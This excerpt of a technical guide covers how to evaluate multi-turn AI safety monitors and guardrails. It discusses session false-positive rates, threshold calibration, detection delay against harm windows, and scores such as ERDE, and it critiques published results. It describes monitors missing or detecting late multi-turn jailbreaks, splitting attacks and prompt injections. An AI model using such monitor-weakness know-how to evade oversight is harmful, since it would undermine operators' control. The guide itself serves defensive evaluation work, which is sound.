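| Turns in the session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session rate, independent errors | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 22% | 39% |
| Session rate, fully correlated errors | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A per-session false-positive rate is hard to interpret without the session lengths. It also depends on how often the classifier runs. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that first checks the conversation after three messages, then every five messages while nothing looks suspicious. A harmless conversation of 32 messages would get about six checks, so it has fewer chances to trigger a false alarm than it would with a classifier that checks every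 message.

The simplest way to report the effect of length is to group sessions by length and give the rate and the number of sessions in each group. An operator can then reweight the rates to match their own product. Here is an invented example:

| Length | False-positive rate | Share of test sessions | Share of the product's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 turns | 0.5% | 80% | 20% |
| 6–20 turns | 2% | 18% | 40% |
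| More than 20 turns | 8% | 2% | 40% |

The same classifier has an overall false-positive rate per session of 0.9% on the test set and 4.1% on the product. If 2% of 1,000 test sessions are long, the test set has only 20 long sessions, which is too few to estimate their 8% false-positive rate reliably.

Long sessions may also cover different subjects from short ones, so a higher rate doesn't prove that length is the cause. To check, a tester can take only the sessions with more than 20 turns and report the share flagged by turns 5, 10 and 20. If most of the flags come by turn 5, subject matter is a more likely explanation than length.

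### Fixing recall or fixing the false-positive rate

The session rate also depends on the threshold, which testers usually set in one of two ways. They either choose a threshold that catches a given share of attacks and report how many harmless sessions it flags, or choose one that flags a given share of harmless sessions and report recall.

Mishra and colleagues tried both methods on two versions of CRA-Net. They trained the adversarial version so that its internal summary of a session would not reveal the session's attack family, hoping this would make it rely less on cues specific to one family. The attacks came from the five-family version of CRA-Bench, and the harmless sessions were 1,000 ShareGPT chats.

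| How they chose the threshold | Version of CRA-Net | Threshold | Harmless chats flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall on attacks | Standard | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| 90% recall on attacks | Adversarial | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
| At most 1% of harmless chats | Standard | 0.774 | at most 1% | 64% |
| At most 1% of harmless chats | Adversarial | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

With recall fixed, both versions would be useless in a product. The threshold for 90% recall depends on the lowest-scoring tenth of the attacks, so a few that are hard to detect can lower it into the range of scores that ordinary chats receive.

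Operators should generally choose a fixed false-positive rate rather than a fixed recall, because they have plenty of harmless traffic to measure false positives on but no representative sample of future attacks. Fixing recall makes more sense when a missed attack would do so much harm that the operator will accept whatever false-positive rate results.

The adversarial version has the best result in the table, but that result is fragile. Raising the threshold by only 0.016 took the false-positive rate from 100% to zero, so all 1,000 harmless chats scored within that range. If a different kind of chat, or a small change to the classifier, raised the scores by 0.02, the classifier would flag nearly every harmless chat. Mishra and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same 1,000 chats, so they didn't measure the zero rate on new data.

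Recall also appears to rise from 90% to 100% when the threshold is raised, which can't happen on the same sessions. Perhaps the 90% is the target on the validation data rather than a result on the test set. Even then, about a tenth of the validation attacks would score below 0.476 while every test attack scored at least 0.492, which would be very unlikely with a random split. I would not rely on the 100% figure until someone reproduces it.

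Mishra and colleagues also report conflicting false-positive rates on ShareGPT chats for thresholds set on the first release of CRA-Bench. In their text, the rate is 11.6% for the standard version and zero for the adversarial version, but in their table the rates are zero and 60%. The text and table agree for the paraphrased three-family release, where the rate is 20% for the standard version and zero for the adversarial version.

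### Choosing the threshold on separate data

A threshold that flags 1% of one set of harmless sessions may flag more of the next set, especially if the first set was small. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a correction for this. Applied to conversations, their false-alarm rate is the session false-positive rate. The tester needs a calibration set of n harmless sessions, kept apart from the test set. They lower the threshold as far as possible while

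(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

where k is the number of calibration sessions that the classifier flags. With 1,000 sessions and a target of 1%, k can be at most 9. With fewer than 99 sessions, even k = 0 doesn't satisfy the condition, so the set is too small for a 1% target.

The extra 1 accounts for the next, unseen session. If that session comes from the same source as the calibration sessions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The method, called conformal risk control, therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below the target on average over possible calibration sets.

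A threshold chosen on one calibration set can still produce a true false-positive rate above the target by chance. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also use a stricter rule that keeps the true rate below the target with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation would allow only four flags in 1,000 sessions instead of nine. This raises the threshold and loses some recall.

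In a test on multi-turn red-team conversations using Llama Guard's scores, false alarms stayed within the limits but recall stayed below 80%. Calibration can control false alarms but can't make the classifier better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones. The guarantee applies to the calibration mix as a whole, so the false-positive rate for long sessions can exceed the target if the rate for short ones is below it.

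The loss of recall can be modest. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to single emails, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier. The false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

All these guarantees assume that the classifier and the traffic stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that one update to the underlying model raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% with the threshold unchanged.

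Choosing the threshold on the test set can also inflate other results. For their main results, Pramod and colleagues gave each monitor the threshold with the best timing score among those that flagged at most 10% of the harmless test sessions. The timing score is the share of attacks whose first flag falls inside the harm window. They repeated the analysis with thresholds chosen on separate harmless sessions, using 500 random splits. With Gemma 4 as the underlying model, the timing score for splitting attacks fell by about 0.12 on average, while recall hardly changed.

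The change also reversed the ranking of the two action-framed monitors. The one that reads the full prefix fell from 0.43 to 0.26, while the one that reads only the current message stayed at about 0.33. A stricter threshold can move a first flag from before the harm window to inside it, so the researchers could improve the timing score by searching for the right threshold, which an operator who sets the threshold from harmless traffic alone can't do.

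In one of these splits, the calibration set had only 58 harmless sessions. Across 12 combinations of monitor and underlying model, thresholds meant to flag 10% of harmless sessions flagged between 1.3% and 13.0% of the other 525. Testers should therefore report both the target rate and the rate they measured on the test set.

### When no threshold gives a low rate

Some classifiers can reach a low false-positive rate only by flagging nothing. If 5% of harmless sessions get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least those 5%. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum rate the saturation floor. One of their prompted monitors had a floor of 31%. They also tested three main monitors on two types of attack. When they lowered the false-positive limit from 10% to 2%, five of the six monitor-attack combinations had no usable threshold with Gemma 4.

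Coarse scores cause a similar problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Pramod and colleagues used single whole-number scores from 1 to 10. For one monitor, a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless sessions and a threshold of 10 flagged none, so no threshold gave a false-positive rate close to 10%. Recall at the threshold of 10 was 55%. With locally run models, they averaged five scores, which allowed steps of 0.2.

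A guardrail that reasons before giving its verdict can have the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines one whose scores were at zero or one 99.8% of the time. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Before promising an operator a particular threshold, it helps to count the distinct scores and find the lowest nonzero false-positive rate.

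### How uncertain is the rate?

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty about the false-positive rate. The scam detector described above flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations, or 2.7%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well with small counts, runs from 1.0% to 6.7%, so the true rate could be less than half the measured rate or more than twice as high.

For more complicated measures, testers often use a bootstrap to estimate a 95% confidence interval. They randomly draw as many sessions as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and recompute the measure. They do this 1,000 or more times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

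When bootstrapping a confidence interval, the tester should resample whole sessions, because turns in the same session aren't independent. Suppose a test has 200 harmless sessions of 20 turns each, and the classifier flags ten turns in each of four sessions. It has flagged 40 of 4,000 turns, or 1%. Resampling individual turns would give an interval of about 0.7% to 1.3%. Resampling whole sessions gives about 0.25% to 2%, which is nearly three times as wide, because all 40 flags come from only four sessions. If several sessions come from the same user or template, the tester should resample whole users or templates for the same reason.

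If the tester chose the threshold on the test data, each round should choose it again. Pramod and colleagues did this for 2,000 rounds. For the monitor that reads only the current message, no threshold met the 10% limit in 12% of the rounds on splitting attacks. A fixed threshold would have hidden this instability.

The bootstrap fails when there are no flags at all, because every draw also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero. The exact calculation asks how high the true rate q could be before seeing no flags became unlikely. With 1,000 sessions, the 95% upper limit satisfies

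(1 − q)^1000 = 0.05

which gives q of about 0.3%. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of sessions.

Mishra and colleagues report a bootstrap interval of 0% to 0% for the false-positive rate of GPT-4o-mini, which flagged none of the 120 harmless sessions in one test set. The exact upper limit on its true rate is about 2.5%. Neither the interval nor the limit accounts for labeling errors or differences between the test sessions and real traffic.

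### From a rate to a review queue

A 1% false-positive rate can overwhelm reviewers, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a service has one million sessions and one in 10,000 is harmful. With 90% recall, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful sessions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which adds 9,999 false alerts. Reviewers get about 10,090 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are correct. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 840 hours.

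| False-positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

The table counts one alert per session. If the system sends a separate alert for every flagged turn and doesn't group them, reviewers will have even more to read.

The 10% limit in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark is therefore far too loose for sending every flag to a human reviewer. They chose it because it was the loosest common limit at which most of their monitors had a usable threshold. It may be good enough for comparing monitors, or for deciding which sessions a slower classifier should check next.

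Precision on a test set can be misleading because it depends on the share of attacks, which the tester chooses. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) reports 81.5% precision for a formula that detects multi-turn attacks. The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Attacks made up 5.5% of the test set. At one attack per 10,000 sessions, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 0.75% precision. The paper cites the 81.5% as evidence that the formula is specific enough for production, but that would hold only where attacks are very common.

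F1 includes precision, so Pramod and colleagues avoid it for the same reason. Recall and the session false-positive rate don't depend on the share of attacks the way precision does, so an operator can combine them with their own estimate of how common harmful sessions are.

In the million-session example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half the alerts to be correct. A tester would need about 33,000 harmless sessions to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, even if the classifier flagged none of them.

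## How is detection delay measured?

A classifier can have high recall and a low false-positive rate and still flag every attack too late to stop it. Detection delay measures how late the flag comes:

delay = first flag − onset turn

A delay of zero means the classifier flagged the session on the onset turn. A negative delay means it flagged the session earlier, and the delay is infinite if it never flags the session.

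In the running example, the agent first agrees to something harmful at turn 4, the evidence onset. The delay from that turn depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | First flag | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | turn 3 | −1 |
| 0.30 | turn 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | turn 5 | +1 |
| 0.80 | turn 7 | +3 |
| 0.95 | turn 8 | +4 |
| 0.96 | never | infinite |

Like a recall figure, a delay figure therefore needs the session false-positive rate at the same threshold beside it.

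Averaging signed delays can hide large errors. If a classifier flags one attack four turns early and another four turns late, its mean delay is zero, the same as if it had flagged both on time. It's safer to report early and late flags separately.

### Turns, messages, tokens or seconds

Turns are a natural unit for measuring detection delay in ordinary chat. For agents, Pramod and colleagues count messages. Because each tool call gets its own result, a step with three calls can take five messages, so a delay of five messages may be only one step.

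Detection delay is usually measured in tokens for a guardrail that checks a reply while the assistant is writing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* measures how soon the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags unsafe text. Annotators rarely agree on the exact token where a reply becomes unsafe, so they marked the first unsafe sentence. The Qwen team dropped samples with inconsistent labels, which left 813 with only a final reply and 569 that also included the model's reasoning.

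In the first group, the first flagged token fell inside the marked sentence about 86% of the time. With reasoning included, the guardrail detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Both figures may be a little high, because a flag on the last word of a long sentence counts as an exact hit and the samples the team dropped were probably the hardest to time.

Times reported in seconds usually measure how long the classifier takes to compute its score, rather than detection delay. Yu and colleagues give the example of SentGuard, which takes about 36 milliseconds per check. If the assistant pauses for a check after each chunk of text, 16 checks add 576 milliseconds to the reply. If it writes the next chunk during each check, while unchecked text is held back from the user, the added time falls to 36 milliseconds. The detection delay in tokens is the same in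 both cases because the checks cover the same text.

"Latency" can mean the time a guardrail needs to process a turn or the number of turns it takes to detect an attack. Albrethsen and colleagues use it for both, reporting that their guardrail, DeepContext, needs 19 milliseconds per turn and takes an average of 4.24 turns to detect an attack.

### Similar names for different quantities

Researchers also count turns from different starting points. Suppose the running example has its onset at turn 4, its first flag at turn 5, and its first clearly harmful reply at turn 6:

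| Quantity | Formula | Value | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to detection | first flag, counted from the start | 5 | lower |
| Delay | first flag − onset turn | 1 | close to zero |
| Lead time | turn of the harmful reply − first flag | 1 | higher |
| Turns remaining | last turn − first flag | 3 | higher |

Adding two turns of small talk at the start would raise turns to detection from 5 to 7 and leave the other three values unchanged. Adding two turns at the end would raise turns remaining from 3 to 5, although the classifier's behavior would be the same.

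Mean turns to detection is the average number of turns from the start of a conversation to the first flag, taken over many attacks. It is only comparable between classifiers tested on the same sessions, because long harmless openings make every classifier look slow. Hu and colleagues also count from the start and want the first flag on a jailbreak to come as early as possible. A classifier that flags every conversation at the first message would meet that goal, so they combine it with accuracy.

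Mishra and colleagues use "time-to-detect" inconsistently. They define it as the number of turns remaining before the labelled onset, but they report the number of turns between the first flag and the end of the session. The standard version of CRA-Net scores 1.83 and the adversarial version 3.65. All the sessions have eight turns, so the first flags come on average at about turns 6.2 and 4.4, and a higher score means earlier detection. They also recommend choosing a threshold that minimises time-to-detect, which would select the slowest detection if applied to the quantity they report.

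The adversarial version flags sessions earlier but also raises many more false alarms. At the thresholds used for these figures, it flagged 29% of the harmless sessions, compared with 0.8% for the standard version.

*SafeDream* uses lead time. Its reference point is the first turn at which at least two of three safety classifiers judge the assistant's reply harmful. An appendix moves this point by requiring one classifier or all three, and compares SafeDream with several other systems, including WildGuard, an open guardrail model:

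| Classifiers that must judge the reply harmful | SafeDream's lead | WildGuard's lead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | −1.53 | −3.17 | 1.64 |
| At least two | 1.11 | −0.53 | 1.64 |
| All three | 1.54 | −0.12 | 1.66 |

SafeDream's flags are the same under both rules, but on average they count as a turn and a half late under the first and more than a turn early under the second. As with errors in the onset turn, the difference between the two systems hardly changes, but a single lead time does not reliably indicate how much warning an operator will get.

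A lead of zero also means different things for the two systems, because SafeDream runs before the assistant replies, while WildGuard classifies the finished reply.

### What to do with missed attacks

A missed attack has no first flag, so it drops out of any average over detected attacks. A classifier that catches only the most obvious attacks can therefore look very fast. Albrethsen and colleagues tested ten guardrails on 210 multi-turn attacks with a median length of seven turns. Six of them are shown here, with a last column that counts each miss as if the flag had come at turn 8, just after a typical attack ends:

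| Guardrail | Recall | Mean turns to detection | Mean with each miss counted as turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.36 | 3.12 | 6.2 |
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 4.24 | 4.9 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.54 | 4.56 | 6.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.57 | 5.03 | 6.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 6.09 | 7.2 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 8.00 | 8.0 |

Qwen3Guard has the shortest mean delay, but that mean covers only the 76 or so attacks it caught, while DeepContext's covers about 174. Albrethsen and colleagues warn that low recall "artificially suppresses" Qwen3Guard's figure. When missed attacks are counted too, DeepContext is clearly the fastest. But low recall doesn't always make a guardrail look fast. Azure Prompt Shield caught the fewest attacks and has the longest mean delay, perhaps because the few it caught became explicit only near the end of their conversations.

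A smaller example makes the choice of penalty easier to see. Suppose there are ten attacks. Detector A catches nine, with delays of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 turns. Detector B catches four, with delays of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean delay over detected attacks is 2.0 turns for A and 0.5 for B, so B looks four times as fast. If each miss costs five turns, the ranking reverses:

A: (9 × 2.0 + 1 × 5) / 10 = 2.3

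B: (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 5) / 10 = 3.2

The penalty of five turns per miss is a choice. The two detectors tie at a penalty of 3.2 turns, and B ranks ahead again below that. A tester who uses a penalty should set it before seeing the results and report the penalty at which the ranking changes.

Comparing the detectors only on attacks that both caught avoids the need for a penalty. But those attacks are likely to be the easy ones, and a comparison with B would include at most four.

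Another option is to report the miss rate with the median and 90th percentile delay. Among the attacks it detects, A has a median delay of 2 turns and a 90th percentile of 4, and it misses 10% of all attacks. B has a median of 0.5 and a 90th percentile of 1, but it misses 60%. Counting misses as infinite delays is more informative. A's median and 90th percentile are still 2 and 4, but both of B's become infinite because it caught fewer than half of the attacks.

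The formula for mean lead in *SafeDream* averages over all attacks but doesn't define the lead for a missed attack, and the system missed 11.3% of attacks on its main test set (88.7% recall). The paper also reports that SafeDream flagged attacks earlier than WildGuard in 98.1% of cases. With that many attacks missed, the 98.1% can't be a share of all attacks, so it probably covers only a subset, such as the attacks that SafeDream caught.

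### Curves of the share detected

A curve of the share of attacks caught by each turn needs no penalty. Misses stay in the denominator, so a detector that misses many attacks has a curve that levels off early:

| Caught within | 0 turns | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Detector B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The curves cross between one and two turns, which none of the averages above shows. If a flag is useless more than one turn after the onset, B is the better detector despite its low recall.

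*TERM* (2026), a study of a jailbreak defence that monitors the assistant while it writes, tabulates the share of attack prompts caught by successive steps. The researchers set each threshold so that at most 5% of harmless replies would trigger a flag within 32 steps, where the first step comes just before the first token, and then kept it fixed. By step 32, their own signal had caught 77% of attack prompts and a simpler signal, attention entropy, had caught 75%, so recall at that step alone would have made the two look almost equally good. By step 4, however, the figures were 65% and 46%. Attack prompts count as positives whether or not the reply turned out to be harmful, so the figures measure how quickly a signal detects an attack.

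Sessions of different lengths complicate these curves. If a session ends at turn 6 with no flag, the tester knows only that the first flag would have come after turn 6, if at all. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a death or relapse, has standard methods for this.

Researchers already apply these methods to language models, though to the models' own failures. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures the turn at which a model under pressure first gives a wrong answer, and treats conversations that stay correct for eight turns as censored. The study values the approach because it separates whether a failure happens from when it happens. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) does the same for the first unsafe reply in dialogues of up to ten turns, using the Kaplan–Meier estimator. To apply that estimator to a guardrail,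 the tester makes the first flag the event:

unflagged share after turn t = (1 − d(1)/n(1)) × … × (1 − d(t)/n(t))

Here n(i) is the number of attacks still running and unflagged just before turn i, and d(i) is the number first flagged at that turn. A tester can count turns from the onset instead, but then has to report flags raised before it separately.

Suppose a classifier flags four of ten attacks on the onset turn. Two of the other six attacks end on that turn, and the classifier flags two of the remaining four one turn later. It has then caught six of the ten attacks, or 60%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the unflagged share is (1 − 4/10) × (1 − 2/4), or 30%, so the estimated share caught is 70%. The estimate is higher because it assumes the classifier would have caught one of the two attacks that ended if they had continued.

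This assumption is reasonable if those two sessions ended because the recording stopped at a fixed length, but wrong if they ended because the attacker had got what they wanted, since a later flag would have been useless. The plain share of 60% is the right figure for attacks like those in TurnGate's test set, which all stop at the closure turn.

A survival curve can also be reduced to a single number. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to a fixed limit. In the example with detectors A and B, this measure with a five-turn limit is 2.3 for A and 3.2 for B if all ten attacks continue for at least five turns after the onset. The five-turn penalty gives the same figures because both methods count a miss as five turns. The evaluator has to choose the limit, just as with the penalty.

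### Scoring against the harm window

A delay has one reference point, but the harm window has two, the first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues use the window to split recall into three parts:

recall = early share + timely share + late share

A flag is early if it comes before the window, timely if it comes inside it and late if it comes after it. The early, timely and late shares are each measured against all harmful sessions, and the rest are missed. If a classifier flags 30 of 100 harmful sessions early, 50 in time and 5 late, and misses 15, its recall is 85% and its timely share is 50%.

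Interval credit is the score for a single session. It is 1 if

evidence onset ≤ first flag ≤ execution onset

and 0 otherwise. The average over all harmful sessions is the timely share. In the running example, the window runs from turn 4 to turn 7, so thresholds of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80 all earn full credit. Thresholds of 0.20 and 0.95 earn nothing, because the first is a turn early and the second a turn late. A miss also earns nothing, so interval credit needs no penalty or special rule for missed attacks.

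The three shares add up to recall only when all are measured at the same threshold. The thresholds for recall and interval credit can differ in the main results of Pramod and colleagues, so subtracting the published interval credit from the published recall doesn't give the share of early and late flags.

Interval credit also depends on the width of the window. The benchmark's median window is ten messages for splitting attacks and two for prompt injections. If a classifier placed its first flag at random in a 40-message session, the flag would land in a ten-message window 25% of the time and in a two-message window 5% of the time, so the same credit is more impressive on prompt injections. A tester could report this chance level next to the score.

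If the window has a strict start, a monitor can lose all credit for flagging one message too early. One of the benchmark's monitors scores every message, including the user's, and it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. That flag is one message early and earns no credit when delay is counted in messages, but the delay is zero when counted in turns, because the request and the reply belong to the same turn. When Pramod and colleagues accepted flags up to four messages before the window, interval credit rose by 0.14 to 0.27 for the five monitors they compared, but the monitors' ranking stayed the same.

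### Delays built into the classifier

Part of a delay can come from the classifier's schedule, since a classifier can only flag a session when it runs. The scam detector described earlier, which checks after three messages and then every five, runs at messages 3, 8 and 13. If the harm starts at message 4, the delay is at least four messages, however good the underlying model is. If the harm is equally likely to start at any message between checks, this schedule adds two messages to the delay on average.

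Some classifiers also need several turns of history before they can give a useful score. If a classifier needs w turns, then

minimum delay = max(0, w − onset turn)

With w = 6, the flag comes at least two turns late if the onset is at turn 4, but has no built-in delay if the onset is at turn 6 or later.

Mishra and colleagues give a stricter limit for the part of their guardrail that tracks whether the assistant is refusing less often. This part fits a trend line to recent replies, over six turns by default, and they argue that it can't detect a decline in refusals until at least one full window after the decline begins. In an eight-turn session with an onset at turn 5, a signal using the default window would come after the session ended.

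That limit seems too strict. If the assistant refuses five times and then complies, a line fitted to those six replies already has a slope, so the signal can change on the first compliant reply, though it may take several more turns to reach the threshold. A longer window makes the signal less sensitive to one unusual reply but slower to respond to a real change. Mishra and colleagues suggest four to ten turns for most uses.

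Waiting for confirmation also adds delay. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms and usually delays detection by just one token. Waiting for a second suspicious turn would be much riskier, because the assistant may complete the harmful action in the meantime.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits detection delay by combining six rules that match a pattern across two adjacent turns with four that need only one turn. The two-turn rules can't trigger before the second of those turns. But the system checks the rules before releasing each reply, so a flag on the turn that completes a pattern can still block that turn's reply.

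## How can delay and false alarms be compared together?

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes its flags earlier but false alarms more common, so an evaluator needs to know both delay and the false alarm rate to decide which of two classifiers is better. A useless classifier can score perfectly on either measure alone, by flagging every session at turn 1 to avoid delay or by flagging nothing to avoid false alarms. The evaluator can hold one measure fixed and compare the other, plot one against the other, combine them into a single score, or use methods from the statistics of change detection.

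### Fixing the false-positive rate

The simplest comparison sets each classifier's threshold so that all of them meet the same limit on false positives, then looks at timing. Pramod and colleagues write this as a constrained problem. They choose the monitor and threshold that

maximise P(first flag falls inside the harm window | harmful session)

subject to P(first flag is finite | harmless session) ≤ α

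The first line is the timely share, the average of interval credit over harmful sessions. The second is the session false-positive rate, which they limit to 10%. Two of their monitors, both running on Gemma 4, change places depending on the measure. These are the results on splitting attacks:

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | Timely share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the action in the current message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
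| Rates the intent of all the tasks so far | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |

The intent monitor ranks sessions better and catches more attacks than the action monitor, but its first flag falls inside the window half as often, mostly because it flags too early. Part of this gap comes from the strict start of the window. The intent monitor is the better choice for a team that reviews sessions afterwards, and the action monitor for an operator who wants to let the agent work until it does something harmful.

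Schirmer and colleagues also compared monitors under the same limits on false alarms. Their monitor applies one threshold at every turn. E-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in an unsafe conversation than in a safe one, and raises an alarm when that ratio is high enough. On red-team conversations scored by Llama Guard, one version of e-valuator caught the most attacks, but the single threshold flagged attacks earlier.

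Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the attacks each monitor caught, so that result doesn't prove the single threshold is faster on the same attacks. They also measure delay as a fraction of the conversation, so a flag at turn 4 of 8 counts as 0.5 regardless of when the harm began.

### Plotting delay against false alarms

A comparison of detectors at one false-positive rate may not hold at another. Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, therefore plot how timely a detector's alarms are against its false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. They had in mind tasks such as spotting fraud in a stream of phone calls. Provost (2001), in slides also titled *Activity Monitoring*, adds that repeated alarms don't all have equal value and that testers should count false alarms per unit of time, though the natural unit for a guardrail is the session.

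Take detectors A and B from the earlier example, which caught nine and four of ten attacks. With a miss counted as five turns, their mean delays were 2.3 and 3.2 turns. Suppose each also wrongly flags 3.3% of harmless sessions. Other thresholds might give these invented figures:

| Session false-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | 3.3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, mean delay | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
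| Detector B, mean delay | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The curves cross somewhere between 1% and 3.3%. A tester who compared the detectors only at a 10% false-positive rate would recommend A, which is the wrong choice for an operator who can tolerate only 0.1%. If one curve were lower everywhere, the choice would be easy. An average over the whole curve is less useful because most of the curve covers false-positive rates that no operator would accept.

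Many studies report only one combination of delay and false-positive rate per system. On its main test set, *SafeDream* reports a false-positive rate of 7.9% for its own system and 22.4% for WildGuard at its default threshold. SafeDream also flags attacks earlier, so the two can be ranked without matching their false-positive rates. SafeDream is harder to rank against TARS, a method that trains the assistant itself to refuse. If refusals count as flags, TARS has a lower false-positive rate (5.9%) but a shorter lead (0.38 turns, against SafeDream's 1.11).

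The same problem affects a test of SafeDream's design. Removing CUSUM, the component that accumulates evidence over turns, lengthened the lead from 1.11 to 1.49 turns and raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. The paper concludes that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms, but raising the threshold on the simpler version would suppress them too. Without a curve for each version, we can't tell whether CUSUM improves the trade-off or just shortens the lead in exchange for fewer false alarms.

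Some classifiers can't be placed on such a plot because their verdicts have no detection turn. This was the case when Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge complete transcripts.

### One score with a deadline: ERDE

Researchers who look for signs of depression in people's online posts faced the same trade-off years earlier. Losada and Crestani (2016), in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, proposed the early risk detection error, or ERDE. A system reads each user's posts in order and may raise an alarm after any of them. Its cost for that user is:

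| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| False alarm | c_fp |
| Miss | c_fn |
| Correct alarm after k posts | c_tp × lc(k) |
| Correctly no alarm | 0 |

The cost of delay follows an S-shaped curve:

lc(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

The parameter o acts as a deadline. The curve is close to 0 well before it, exactly 0.5 at k = o, and close to 1 well after it. ERDE is the average penalty over all users, so lower is better. Losada and Crestani suggest setting c_fn to 1 and c_fp to the share of positive users. When late alarms have severe consequences, they also set c_tp to 1, which gives a very late alarm the same penalty as a miss.

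To apply this to detectors A and B, suppose the test has 90 harmless sessions, each detector wrongly flags three, and harm begins at turn 1 in all ten attacks. Then k is the delay plus one, and c_fp is 10/100, or 0.1. With a deadline of 5:

A: (1.51 for nine catches + 1 miss + 3 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.028

B: (0.13 for four catches + 6 misses + 3 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.064

A is clearly better. But with a deadline of 2, A's later catches are penalized more heavily and the scores are almost equal, at 0.075 and 0.078. The deadline also mattered in *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (2023), where systems that did well with a deadline of 30 posts did less well with a deadline of 5.

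If harm begins later in the session, a tester should count k from the turn where it begins. Otherwise, with a deadline of 5, a classifier that immediately flags an attack starting at turn 12 receives almost the same penalty as one that misses it.

The suggested value of c_fp, the cost of a false alarm, is a bigger problem for guardrails. In the example with a deadline of 5, a system that never raises an alarm scores 0.100, and one that flags every session at turn 1 scores 0.092. The two scores stay close however rare attacks are, because c_fp falls along with the share of attacks. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, c_fp becomes 0.0001, so one miss counts as much as 10,000 interrupted users. Few operators would accept that ratio, so they should set c_fp according to how bad a false alarm is for them relative to a miss.

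ERDE can also give a weak system a respectable score. In a shared test described in *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019), 52 of 401 users were depressed, so a system that flagged no one would score 13.0%. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) considers a system that flags only 18 of the depressed users, all of whom wrote few messages. With a deadline of 50 posts, it would score 8.48% despite missing about two-thirds of the depressed users.

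### Latency-weighted F1

Sadeque and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*, identified several problems with ERDE and proposed a different score. Each correct alarm gets a penalty that starts at 0 for an alarm after the first post and rises towards 1:

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(k − 1)))

speed = 1 − median penalty over correct alarms

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

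A perfect system scores 1. The tester chooses p, which controls how fast the penalty grows. It may be easiest to pick the turn at which the penalty should reach one half. For the same two detectors:

| Score | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERDE, deadline at turn 5 | 0.028 | 0.064 | A |
| ERDE, deadline at turn 2 | 0.075 | 0.078 | A |
| F1, ignoring delay | 0.82 | 0.47 | A |
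| Latency-weighted F1, half penalty at turn 5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | A |
| Latency-weighted F1, half penalty at turn 2 | 0.16 | 0.35 | B |

The order reverses in the last row, although the flags are identical. It also differs from ERDE's order at the same deadline, because the two scores treat late catches differently. With c_tp equal to c_fn, ERDE never penalizes a late catch more than a miss. Latency-weighted F1 computes speed only over the attacks a system caught, so a late catch can lower the score, though it shouldn't score worse than a miss. If B caught a fifth attack four turns late, its score in the last row would fall from 0.35 to 0.28.

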